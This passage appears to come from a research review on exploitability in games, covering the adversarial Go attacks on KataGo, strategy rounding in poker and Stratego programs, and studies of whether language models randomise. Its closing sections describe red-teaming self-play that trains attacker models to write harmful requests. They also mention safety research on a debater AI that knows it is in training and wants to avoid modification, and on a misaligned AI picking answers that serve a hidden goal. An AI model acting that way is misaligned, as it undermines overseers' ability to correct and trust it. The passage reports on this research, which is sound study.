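| KataGo, December 2023 | Not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last exploiter in the series | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained exploiter | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
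| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained exploiter | Cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the non-cyclic attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. It then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position.

The defences made attacks harder to find, and more search often helped, as the 4% result shows. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account from the research group FAR.AI, the exploiter in the table's second row won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But none of the defended programs withstood a newly trained exploiter. Humans saw only minor differences between the cyclic attacks and could defend against all of them with similar ease, but KataGo seemed to need to learn each one separately.

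The transformer also lost, so convolution was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining explanation is self-play itself, because an agent that always faces an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way has little incentive to explore unusual positions. They suggest that training against a larger and more varied set of attacks might work, but the computation required is a serious obstacle, since finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training the defence. They also suggest methods that seek an equilibrium, such as PSRO or the one behind DeepNash, but did not test them.

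#### Go since 2024

More recent evidence comes mostly from human play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match where he received a two-stone handicap in each game. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied the program for months. It describes sound territorial play in the deciding game and does not mention a cyclic attack. Shin said he was not confident he could win consistently with this handicap.

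A month later, the former world number one Ke Jie claimed in a livestream that people can now beat the top programs by deliberately playing senseless-looking moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). The claim fits the earlier attacks, but it is anecdotal.

Another line of work replaces a network's judgement with proof. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks on KataGo as one reason to study programs that solve local problems exactly. A proof that a group survives has to cover every relevant reply, including unusual ones. The study analyses 83 solved problems, each about the survival of a group in one part of the board, so this is far from a way to play whole games.

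### Finding gaps when exploitability is out of reach

Nobody can calculate exact exploitability for full-sized Stratego, no-limit hold'em or Go, so researchers rely on the lower bound mentioned earlier, which any opponent's results provide:

exploitability ≥ the opponent's average winnings − the value of the game to the opponent

If a win in Go is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the players alternate colours, the average value of the game is zero. An exploiter that wins 97% of games then scores 0.94 on average, so the agent's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a maximum of 1.

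*Local best response*, which Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced for poker in 2017, finds such an opponent without training one. It is given the agent's policy, and after each action it updates the probability of every hand the agent might hold. It then picks the action that would earn the most if it only checked or called for the rest of the hand. In Kuhn poker, it would immediately start betting the jack because player 2 folds too many queens. But it can miss an exploit that depends on a planned sequence of bluffs, because it evaluates each action as if it will not bet again. Wang and colleagues note that the method also relies on heuristics specific to poker, so it cannot be applied to Go.

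A trained exploiter can learn longer plans. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues developed a method similar to victim-play at around the same time and tested it on a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. According to Wang and colleagues, the Timbers exploiter won 90% of games against the copy without search and 65% when the copy searched with 800 visits. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that needs less compute. Without first training an exploiter, it looks for situations in which an agent plays badly.

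We learn much less when an exploiter fails, because the agent may be robust or the exploiter's training may have gone badly. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, the exploiters from rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the KataGo versions they had trained on, which made those versions look robust. The exploiter from round nine then beat all of those versions, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier exploiters had probably got stuck during training.

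Matches between ordinary agents are even less reliable as a test. In Kuhn poker, a player 2 that folds every queen to a bet does as well as an equilibrium player against the player 1 with a = 0, however many games they play, because that opponent never bets. Results can also be *intransitive*. KataGo beats professionals, the cyclic exploiter beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the exploiter, so these players can't be ranked consistently. Results against weak opponents also reveal little. Ataraxos won between 97 and 99 of 100 games against each of five older Stratego programs, but Sokota and colleagues consider this benchmark only a sanity check.

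Human experts are better at finding weaknesses, but only if they have reason to look. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 counted games on an online Stratego site in 2022. Sokota and colleagues point out that these opponents were far from the top level and did not know they were facing a program or that its strategy was fixed. Someone who found a weakness therefore had no reason to try it again. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

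The series between Ataraxos and Niemeijer was a better test in these respects, but twenty games still cover very few lines of play. If a weakness came up by chance in one game in a hundred, it would not appear in 82% of twenty-game series. An expert can steer towards a weakness, but only after suspecting that it exists. Strong players had little reason to try the strategy that exposed KataGo's problem with rings, and a program that was bad at Go found it.

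## What happens when randomness is removed from a trained policy?

Developers often delete the actions a trained policy rarely takes. This *rounding* can remove mistakes left over from training, but also bluffs that protect the rest of the strategy. It makes the policy more predictable because, unlike the purification in Harsanyi's theorem, it does not replace the lost randomness with private information.

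### Two kinds of rounding

Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, tested two versions. *Thresholding* deletes every action whose probability is below a cut-off ε and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

π′(a) = π(a) / Σ_{b: π(b) ≥ ε} π(b) if π(a) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

With a cut-off of 0.15, the probabilities 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05 become 0.59, 0.41, 0 and 0. The second version, which poker programmers call purification, keeps only the most likely action at each information state and splits the probability equally among exact ties. An action with probability 0.51 is then always chosen, even if the alternative had probability 0.49.

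The result of removing randomness can depend on how the programmer divides the choices into actions. Suppose a poker policy folds 40% of the time, bets half the pot 30% of the time and bets the whole pot 30% of the time. Keeping only the most likely action makes it fold every time, even though it used to bet 60% of the time.

In Kuhn poker, player 2's equilibrium strategy bluffs with the jack one time in three and calls a bet with the queen one time in three. Keeping only the most likely actions removes both the bluff and the call. Against an equilibrium player 1, this doesn't change player 2's expected winnings, because both actions had the same expected value in each situation. But a player 1 who adapts can bluff with every jack and fold the queen to every bet. Player 2's exploitability therefore rises from 0 to 2/9, as in the earlier example where player 1 could see player 2's mark.

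### When rounding helps against a fixed opponent

For a single decision against a fixed opponent, let ℓ(a) be how much less action a earns than the best action. The policy's average loss is Σ_a π(a) ℓ(a). Always playing the most likely action a\* changes the loss to ℓ(a\*), which is an improvement if a\* loses less than the policy does on average. Being predictable does no harm here because the opponent doesn't adapt.

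Ganzfried and colleagues give a family of games in which the benefit can be as large as we like. Here is the game with their parameter k set to 1. The numbers are player 2's payments to player 1:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays M | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays U | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Player 1 plays D | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose player 1 solves an abstraction that leaves out R. If player 1 plays U with probability x, it earns 2x against L and 1 − x against M. These are equal at x = 1/3, so the abstract equilibrium plays U one time in three and D two times in three. In the full game, however, the only equilibrium is D against R. Against R, the mixture earns

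1/3 × (−4) + 2/3 × (−1) = −2

Rounding it to D earns −1. For general k, the −4 becomes −3k − 1, and rounding gains exactly k.

Rounding can also lower the payoff. If we swap the two numbers in the last column, the abstract equilibrium stays the same, but the equilibrium of the full game becomes U against R. The mixture then earns −3 against R, while rounding it to D earns −4.

### Random games and Leduc poker

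To find out which case is more common, Ganzfried and colleagues generated 1.5 million games with four pure strategies per player and random payoffs between −1 and 1. They solved each game in full, then solved an abstraction without the last row and column. They played player 1's strategy from the abstraction, with and without rounding to the most likely action, against player 2's equilibrium strategy from the full game.

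Rounding helped in 17.44% of games, hurt in 11.48% and changed nothing in 71.08%. Player 1's average payoff rose from −0.0549 to −0.0510, a small but statistically significant gain. The average value of these games is zero by symmetry, so rounding recovered about 7% of the payoff lost to the abstraction.

Rounding left many results unchanged, either because the abstract strategy was already pure or because every pure strategy in the abstract mixture was also in player 1's equilibrium mixture for the full game. In the second case, all of those pure strategies earn the same against the equilibrium opponent. Ganzfried and colleagues could not explain why rounding helped more often than it hurt in the remaining games, and they did not test larger games.

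They also tested 24 strategies for Leduc poker, using the card abstractions from Waugh and colleagues' earlier study. Rounding to the likeliest action improved 19 of them against an equilibrium opponent. The table shows five examples, with losses in thousandths of a small bet per hand:

| Ranks the player distinguishes | Ranks it assumes the opponent distinguishes | Loss before rounding | Loss after rounding |
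|---|---|---|---|
| All three | All three | 46 | 2 |
| King from the other two | King from the other two | 60 | 8 |
| King from the other two | Jack from the other two | 119 | 38 |
| All three | None | 156 | 188 |
| None | None | 387 | 434 |

The best strategy without rounding lost 44, and 14 of the rounded strategies did better. In all five cases where rounding hurt, at least one player used the coarsest abstraction, which treated all private cards the same until the shared card appeared. A very poor abstraction may make the wrong action the most likely one, and rounding then makes the strategy choose it every time.

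Higher cut-offs generally worked better, and whenever keeping only the likeliest action improved a strategy, it did so more than any lower cut-off. But these tests favour rounding, because an equilibrium opponent never adapts to exploit a predictable player.

### The 2010 poker competition

Ganzfried, Andrew Gilpin and Sandholm entered two versions of the same no-limit hold'em program in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. One kept only the most likely action, and the other dropped actions with a probability below 0.15. The first won the division that ranked programs by total winnings. The second came third in a division that repeatedly eliminated the program with the worst head-to-head record.

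The organisers also had the two versions play each other and all the other entrants. The fully rounded version beat the other version by 80 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 23, and got better results than it against every other program except one. The fully rounded version still lost to both versions of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's program, but by less than the other version did.

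The matches compare heavier rounding with lighter rounding, since no version without rounding took part. The opponents were also unlikely to exploit predictable play. Of the 17 entrants with descriptions, 15 used fixed strategies and two made some attempt to exploit their opponents.

### Exploitability by cut-off

The faster best-response calculation described earlier let Ganzfried and colleagues measure what an ideal opponent could win. They applied it to two programs for limit hold'em, their own GS6 and Hyperborean. Exploitability is in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

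| Cut-off | GS6 | Hyperborean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 464 | 235 |
| 0.05 | 326 | 244 |
| 0.15 | 318 | 259 |
| 0.25 | 335 | 278 |
| Likeliest action only | 350 | 437 |

Every amount of rounding lowered GS6's exploitability, and a cut-off of 0.15 worked best. Hyperborean became more exploitable with each increase in rounding, and keeping only the most likely action nearly doubled its exploitability. We therefore cannot tell from success against fixed opponents whether rounding has made a strategy safer.

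Ganzfried and colleagues suggest that rounding reduces overfitting to a coarse abstraction but helps less, or even does harm, when the abstraction is finer. Hyperborean's lower exploitability suggests that it used a finer abstraction, which fits this explanation. However, the programs also differed in other ways, and two are too few to establish a rule.

### Noise or protection?

Training can leave small probabilities in a policy. Suppose CFR plays an action half the time in the first 100 of 1,000 passes and never again. If every pass reaches the information state equally often, the average strategy still plays the action 5% of the time. Softmax policies also keep small probabilities, because they give every legal action some chance of being played. In long games, the resulting mistakes add up. An agent that makes a losing move with probability 0.001 at each turn has a 26% chance of making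 at least one in 300 turns.

But some small probabilities are essential. In the matching pennies game with a prize of 100 for matching tails, player 1's equilibrium strategy shows tails with probability 1/101, so even a cut-off of 0.03 removes tails. Player 2 can then always show tails, which reduces player 1's expected winnings from about 0.99 per game to zero.

Rounding can also remove a bluff while keeping the strong-hand bets that the bluff encourages opponents to call. In the Kuhn poker equilibrium with a = 1/10, player 1 bets the jack 10% of the time and the king 30% of the time. Setting probabilities below 0.15 to zero removes the jack bets but keeps the king bets. An opponent who notices can then fold the queen to every bet, so player 1's exploitability rises from 0 to 1/60 of a chip per hand.

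The more hands an opponent plays, the easier it is to notice that the policy no longer randomises. In 30 hands of Kuhn poker, player 2 holds the jack about ten times. If player 1 checks every hand, an equilibrium player 2 would check all ten jacks with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. A player 2 who never bluffs always checks the jack, and player 1 sees it at the showdown. In no-limit hold'em, most exact situations never recur, so an opponent has to generalise from similar hands. This takes longer, but an opponent with a copy of the program can look for weaknesses before the match.

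An action's value is a better guide to whether it is noise or protection than its probability, which does not distinguish the two. Player 2's bluff with the jack earns as much as checking at equilibrium, while folding the king to a bet earns three chips less than calling. A filter based on accurate values would keep the bluff and remove the fold, even if both had a probability of 1%. In practice, the program has only estimates of these values.

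### Claudico

Claudico, a no-limit hold'em program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals in 2015 and lost by 0.092 big blinds per hand. Ganzfried (2015) explains in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that Claudico used higher probability cut-offs in later betting rounds because training had sampled those rounds less, leaving their probabilities further from convergence.

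Claudico did not round its actions in the last betting round, where it usually computed a new strategy during play. It first had to work out which hands each player might hold, based on the strategies for the earlier rounds. The developers used the unrounded strategies for this calculation, even though Claudico had played the rounded ones, because rounding could have left only a few possible hands. If only one hand remained for Claudico, the search would treat its cards as known to the opponent and produce a strategy that was much too cautious.

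The developers accepted the mismatch because they thought the search would be more reliable this way. The match does not show how much rounding helped, because there was no unrounded version of Claudico to compare with.

### DeepNash

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found that DeepNash's trained policy often gave a small probability to moves that would throw away a won game. An opponent who knew this could make harmless waiting moves until DeepNash made one of these mistakes. The program therefore rounded its probabilities in two steps:

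1. It deleted every action with a probability below 0.03 and rescaled the rest.
2. Starting with the likeliest action, it rounded each probability up to a multiple of 1/32 when placing pieces or 1/16 when moving them. Once the total reached 1, it discarded the remaining actions.

Suppose the probabilities of four actions during play are 0.54, 0.40, 0.04 and 0.02. The first step removes the last action and rescales the others to about 0.55, 0.41 and 0.04. The second step rounds the first two up to 9/16 and 7/16. These add up to 1, so the third action is removed too, even though its probability was above the cut-off.

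DeepNash chose a piece and then a destination as separate actions, so a complete move could survive the 0.03 cutoff even if its overall probability was lower. For example, if the piece and the destination each had probability 1/16, DeepNash would make that move with probability 1/256.

Perolat and colleagues also used rounding in a final stage of training, where the value estimates assumed that the agent would play the rounded policy, with a cut-off of 0.03 and probabilities in multiples of 1/32. Training could therefore account for the removed actions, which is impossible when only the finished policy is rounded. They did not round to a single action because they expected an overly deterministic policy to be exploitable.

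DeepNash still made some obvious mistakes, so it also had a filter based on values. The filter looked two steps ahead and estimated each action's value optimistically, assuming the most favourable hidden pieces when a battle occurred. If this estimate was more than 0.05 below the value of the current position, the filter removed the action, provided there was an alternative. It changed fewer than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns in online matches against humans. It did not significantly improve DeepNash's results against a copy without the filter, but it seemed to prevent some mistakes that DeepNash had made against humans.

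DeepNash's match record reflects all of these changes together, so it does not measure the effect of rounding on its own.

### Obscuro's limited randomness

The Fog of War chess program Obscuro chooses among at most three moves. Zhang and Sandholm let it randomise only when its search estimates that the new strategy is at least as good as the old one against every possibility it considers for the opponent's information. Otherwise, it plays the most probable move.

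Any other move must also be *stable*, meaning it has had positive probability in every iteration during the second half of the search time. This removes moves that appear only briefly as the search strategy fluctuates. Obscuro gives the probability of all excluded moves to the most likely move instead of sharing it among all the moves that remain.

In a 1,000-game match, the standard version of Obscuro scored 70.2% against a version that could randomise among any number of stable moves, whether or not the strategy passed the safety test. Zhang and Sandholm also switched off three other search techniques one at a time, and the standard version scored at most 58.0% against the resulting programs. The match probably understates the full effect of Obscuro's rounding, because the comparison version still excluded unstable moves. However, neither version adapted to the other, and the result does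 not measure exploitability.

Zhang and Sandholm rejected fully deterministic play for Fog of War chess. The game has no private cards to make a fixed strategy unpredictable, so an opponent who knew the strategy could work out where every piece was and would in effect be playing ordinary chess.

One example is a chess opening in which a rare move matters. After White advances the c-pawn two squares and Black replies with the d-pawn, White usually brings out a knight to threaten that pawn, but occasionally moves the queen to threaten the king. No single reply for Black deals with both threats. By mixing these moves, White gains almost a pawn on average.

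Obscuro also remains somewhat random between games because its search does not always give the same result. In 10,000 games against itself, it opened with at least six different moves as White, even though it can choose among no more than three in any one game. An opponent who knows the program therefore cannot simply look up its move. In the 20-game match against Obscuro, the top-ranked human had a night to study the first ten games before playing the rest, which gave the player a small chance to adapt.

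### Sharpening the probabilities

Another option is to make likely actions likelier without deleting the others. The program divides the logits by a number τ before applying softmax, which is equivalent to

π_τ(a) ∝ π(a)^(1/τ)

This τ is also called a temperature, but it is separate from the regularisation temperature used in training. With τ = 1, the program samples from the trained policy. As τ approaches 0, it plays only the most likely action. With τ = 0.1, probabilities of 60% and 40% become 98.3% and 1.7%, but close decisions stay random because 51% and 49% become only 60% and 40%.

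*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses all three settings: τ = 1 to calculate exact exploitability in Liar's Dice, τ = 0 for matches of the Chinese card game dou dizhu, and τ = 0.1 for no-limit hold'em against Slumbot. According to the paper, regularisation makes the policy explore more during training, so the policy has to deal with opening all-in bets that are far from equilibrium play. Lowering τ makes such bets rarer in a match.

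However, an exploitability measured at τ = 1 does not apply to a sharpened policy. In the matching pennies game that pays 2 for matching tails, the equilibrium policy shows heads twice as often as tails and has an exploitability of 0. With τ = 0.1, it shows heads 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often as tails, or 99.9% of the time. Player 2 can then always show tails and pay almost nothing, so player 1's exploitability rises to about 0.66, close to the game's value of 2/3.

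### Why Ataraxos samples

Ataraxos draws its setups directly from the setup network and each move from the probabilities that its search has updated. Players observed that its setups had a less predictable structure than human ones.

Its search already suppresses bad moves according to their estimated values. The update has penalty weights of 0.02 for leaving the move network's policy and 0.002 for leaving the magnet, so the formula for magnetic mirror descent multiplies each move's probability by a factor that includes e^(q/0.022), where q is the move's estimated value. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a move that is 0.1 worse than another has its relative probability cut by a factor of about 94. Equally good moves keep their relative probabilities, apart from the small pull towards the magnet. This works more like DeepNash's value filter than a cut-off, and it can keep useful low-probability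 bluffs if the value estimates are accurate.

Ataraxos sampled its moves in the match that Sokota and colleagues arranged with Niemeijer, and it won even though Niemeijer was free to adapt. Superhuman play in Stratego therefore does not require rounding. Niemeijer never faced a rounded version, so the match does not show whether rounding would have made Ataraxos stronger or easier to exploit.

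## Do language models randomise when a game requires it?

The agents described so far have an output head for the actions of one game, whereas a language model's head covers *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the text so far to compute the probability of each token coming next, samples one, adds it to the text and repeats. To play Kuhn poker, it receives the rules, its card and the betting as text, usually writes out some reasoning, and then names an action. Its policy is the probability of each action given the whole prompt.

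### How chance enters a reply

If the model answers immediately and each action is a single token, the probabilities of that token are its policy. If it reasons first, chance can also enter through the reasoning. For a prompt s and a reasoning text r, the probability of action a is

π(a | s) = Σ_r P(r | s) P(a | s, r)

Suppose the model is player 2 in Kuhn poker and holds the jack after a check. In a third of its replies, the reasoning concludes that it should bluff, and the final token is then "bet" with probability 0.99. In the rest, the reasoning favours checking, and "bet" has probability 0.01. The model therefore bets with probability

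1/3 × 0.99 + 2/3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.34

which is close to the equilibrium. But anyone who looks at the final token's probabilities in a single reply will find either 99% or 1%. The reasoning works like the noise input of the continuous-action networks described earlier. To estimate the policy, we have to generate many complete replies and count the actions, and even 100 replies leave a standard error of about five percentage points. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, mainly count sampled answers for this reason.

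At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely next token, so the same prompt leads to the same reasoning and the same action. This produces a pure strategy, but it may not choose the action the model takes most often when it samples. Suppose the reasoning can open in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first leads to a bet and the other two to a check. The model checks 60% of the time when it samples, but at temperature zero it always bets.

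### Drawing from a stated distribution

In the simplest test, which has no opponent, Yang and Zhang (2025, *Failure to Mix*) asked eight models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, with 100 separate calls for each value of p. At p = 0.45, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2% of calls. All eight models switched almost completely from "0" to "1" as p rose past 0.5, and raising Gemini's temperature to its maximum of 2 made essentially no difference.

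Newer models do the same. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The prompts gave the probability of one of two letters, from 1% to 99%. Each open-weight model gave 480 replies per probability and each commercial model 120, each in a new conversation. When the models reasoned first and the probabilities were unequal, four of the six chose the likelier letter every time. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, when following the stated probabilities would give about 166. Nemotron chose it in 46 of 3,840, when the expected number was about 666.

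Reasoning made Qwen3.8 worse at randomising. Its average error was 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned. Models often write out the result of an imaginary random draw in their reasoning, but that result need not be random. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) prints a reply from Llama 3.1, which had to produce a 1 with probability 75%. The model wrote that it would flip three coins and answer 0 only if all came up heads, then made up the result "tails, heads, tails". Even with real coins, this rule would give a 1 seven times in eight. Foster's keyword search found an imaginary result in 82% of Nemotron's replies and 65% of Gemma's, yet both models almost always answered with the letter that had the higher target probability.

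Showing a model its earlier choices brings the overall frequencies closer to the target but creates a new pattern. When Foster asked for ten decisions in a row at even odds, five of the six models switched letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent who always bet on a switch would usually be right. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent draws would produce that split in about 12 of them.

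Gu and colleagues showed how much an attacker can gain from such biases. They told models to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit them. An attacker succeeds 75% of the time against a uniform choice. Over 1,024 independent calls, an attacker who always chose the server that the model inspected least would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

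Part of the bias may come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When Gu and colleagues asked OLMo3-7B-Think to pick a random digit without reasoning, it gave 3 a probability of 69%. Its base model, which had not had this training, gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%.

### Mixing in matching pennies

In a game, a model also has to work out the probabilities itself. Foster used a version of matching pennies in which player 1 wants to match. I call the actions heads and tails here, although the prompts used neutral letters. Player 1 earns k for matching heads, 2 for matching tails and 1 otherwise. Player 2 earns 2 for a mismatch and 1 for a match.

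 The game used k = 2, 4 and 8, with hypothetical payoffs in units of $10, $100 or $1,000.

In equilibrium, player 1 shows heads half the time whatever k is, because this makes player 2 indifferent. Player 2 shows heads with probability 1/k. (In the earlier game with a prize of 100, player 1's own probability changed because player 2 had to pay the prize. Here player 2 does not pay it.)

All six models responded to their own prize instead. With reasoning and k = 8, they chose heads as player 1 in 95% to 99.7% of replies, compared with 96% of the human subjects in the experiment by Goeree and Holt (2001) that Foster adapted. At k = 2, each model chose heads about half the time because it picked the first-listed action in at least 96% of replies and Foster had listed heads first in half the prompts, not because it was mixing.

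As player 2 with k = 8, Gemma showed heads in 14.7% of replies and Haiku in 16.7%, fairly close to the equilibrium frequency of 1/k, or 12.5%. Their answers varied between replies to the same prompt, so the sampled reasoning was a source of chance here. In some of the replies that Foster read, the model chose tails because tails had the larger equilibrium probability. In the rest, it treated the two actions as equally good and chose heads because heads gave the players more in total. The frequency of heads therefore depends on how often each argument comes up, and neither argument ties it to 1/k.

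### Knowing the probabilities and playing them

These failures mostly happen after the model has calculated the correct probabilities. Foster read 48 replies from Gemma, Qwen3.8 and Haiku in games with k = 4 or 8. By Foster's coding, the models worked out the equilibrium probabilities correctly in 45 replies but argued for a single action in all 48. Yang and Zhang found the same problem in a task without an opponent. A model had to assign a DNA read to one of two genes, given 1,000 earlier reads for gene A and 1,500 for gene B. All five models concluded that they should answer "A" 40% of the time, but they almost never did.

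Stating the equilibrium in the prompt does not make models randomise properly either. The matching pennies prompt in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the 50/50 solution, but according to Foster, the models still settled into choosing the same option almost every time.

The models' reasoning is partly defensible. Against an equilibrium opponent, both actions have the same expected payoff, and Foster's prompt described a one-time decision without asking for a random one. But an opponent with access to the same model can send it the prompt beforehand and see which action it chooses. The defence also fails for the tasks that explicitly asked models to follow given probabilities.

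### Adding a random-number tool

Language models are better at using randomness they are given than at producing their own. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can convert a random number they receive into a draw from another simple distribution. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) tries to avoid the need for outside randomness by having the model write a random string and derive its choice from it. It reports that this method kept a model roughly even with a strong rock-paper-scissors opponent in matches of 100 games.

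Foster instead offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. When the prompt stated the probabilities, the models used the tool almost every time, and their average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 0.9–3.0. Sampling noise alone would produce errors of about that size.

In matching pennies, the models did not always use it. The first three columns of numbers are for player 1 with k = 8. The last two show how much an opponent could earn above its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game.

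| Model | Heads, no tool | Used the tool when offered | Heads, tool offered | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, tool offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 98% | 55.0% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 80% | 58.3% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 92% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 55% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 38% | 78.1% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
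| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 1% | 99.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

To estimate these gains, Foster picked the opponent's best action using half of the replies to each prompt and tested it on the other half. With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gemma rarely used the tool once the prize was large. Nemotron usually did, but as player 2 with k = 8 it showed heads 31% of the time instead of 12.5%, so it was drawing from the wrong distribution.

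A solver could supply the right probabilities, and the results with stated probabilities suggest that a model with a random-number tool would follow them closely. The language model would then only be carrying out a strategy that the solver had computed.

### Poker

There is less evidence from poker, because most studies measure something other than exploitability. *PokerBench* (2025) scored how often models chose the actions a solver recommends, and the models of the time did poorly. This score cannot distinguish a player who mixes two good actions correctly from one who always picks the same action. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) counted chips in Leduc and limit hold'em over 50 deals, each played twice with the seats swapped.

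*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) compared models' individual decisions with an equilibrium computed by a variant of CFR. Three older open-weight models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, played Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and three other small games against four opponents. Each pairing lasted 10,000 hands. The main runs used temperature zero, so a model could be unpredictable only by acting differently with different hidden cards.

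In Kuhn poker, OLMo-2-13B always took the same action from a given seat, whatever its card. A player 2 that ignores its card has an exploitability of 7/18 of a chip per hand if it calls every bet and 19/18 if it folds to every bet. Across all the games, the action never varied with the situation in 16 of 46 testable combinations of model, game and opponent. This number fell to 5 at temperature 0.2. An earlier version of the prompt also gave quite different results for OLMo, so the behaviour depends on the prompt and decoding settings as well as the model.

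Kingston and colleagues also asked the models, in a separate call, what they believed about the opponent's hidden information. Where the models' actions responded to the situation, Qwen2.5-14B chose a best response to its stated belief 19 percentage points more often than chance, while OLMo did so slightly less often than chance. The two prompts described the opponent differently, which may explain part of the mismatch between stated beliefs and actions.

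A model can play predictably without having found the best moves. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) measured the variety in six language models' games against a fixed pool of opponents. Reasoning often made their play much less varied while leaving it far from minimax level. Fine-tuning on several optimal moves per position, instead of one, partly restored the variety.

### Self-play training

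*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters directly on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game through self-play. One network played both seats, and a policy-gradient update made its whole reply more likely after a better result than usual and less likely after a worse one. *SPIRAL* tracked the usual result separately for each game and seat because some seats have an inherent advantage or disadvantage. Player 1 in Kuhn poker, for example, loses slightly on average. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 updates.

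The training was meant to improve general reasoning, and training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 43.4%. These benchmarks don't test whether the model learned to bluff at the right rate. The stated objective is the expected payoff alone, without the entropy bonus or magnet that keeps self-play from cycling. Checking the bluffing rate would take little compute, since Kuhn poker has only twelve information states. A thousand sampled replies at each state would give a good estimate of the policy, whose exploitability could then be calculated exactly.

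In larger games, researchers can train an opponent instead. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents against a Liar's Poker agent that is not a language model, and they won less and less as the agent's training went on. Doing the same with a language model takes much more computation, because the model must generate a full reply for every decision.

Self-play on other tasks shows that entropy can fall quickly. This is a bigger problem in poker than in coding, because opponents can exploit a predictable player. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the entropy of a model that set and solved its own coding problems fell throughout training, more so in the solver's role. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a nearly deterministic solver also leaves the problem-setter with nothing to learn from, because the solver either always or never solves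 a given problem. A different training objective kept the solver's entropy stable, so the collapse is not inevitable.

### Attackers and defenders

Safety researchers use self-play to train one model to write harmful requests and another to refuse them. If the attacker relies on one trick, the defender can learn to block it, so variety matters here too. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker trained against a fixed defender settled on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. Attacks remained more diverse when one model learned both roles together.

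*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that updating the defender delayed the narrowing of attacks, but by iteration 24 the attacks were about as narrow as without the updates. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacker against several different defenders at once, which made its attacks more diverse than training against one.

A varied set of attacks can still be exploitable, because it may use attacks at the wrong frequencies or omit the most damaging one. The attack success rates that these studies report, like those of the Go exploiters, give only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve.

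### Debate and uncertainty about training

These issues also arise in AI safety research on *debate*, in which AIs argue against each other so that a less capable judge can assess their claims. The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks how the game changes if a debater knows it is in training and wants to avoid modification. It points to work that uses imperfect recall to model an AI that is unsure of its situation. If training and deployment look the same to the AI, it is like the absent-minded driver at the two intersections.

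On tasks with many correct answers, a misaligned AI could consistently pick the ones that also serve a hidden goal. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* proposes research on "unexploitable search", which would force the model to randomise among acceptable answers. AISI suggests testing whether entropy bonuses or KL penalties can do this. It also calls for experiments with newer, probabilistic versions of debate, since earlier experiments mostly used protocols close to the original.
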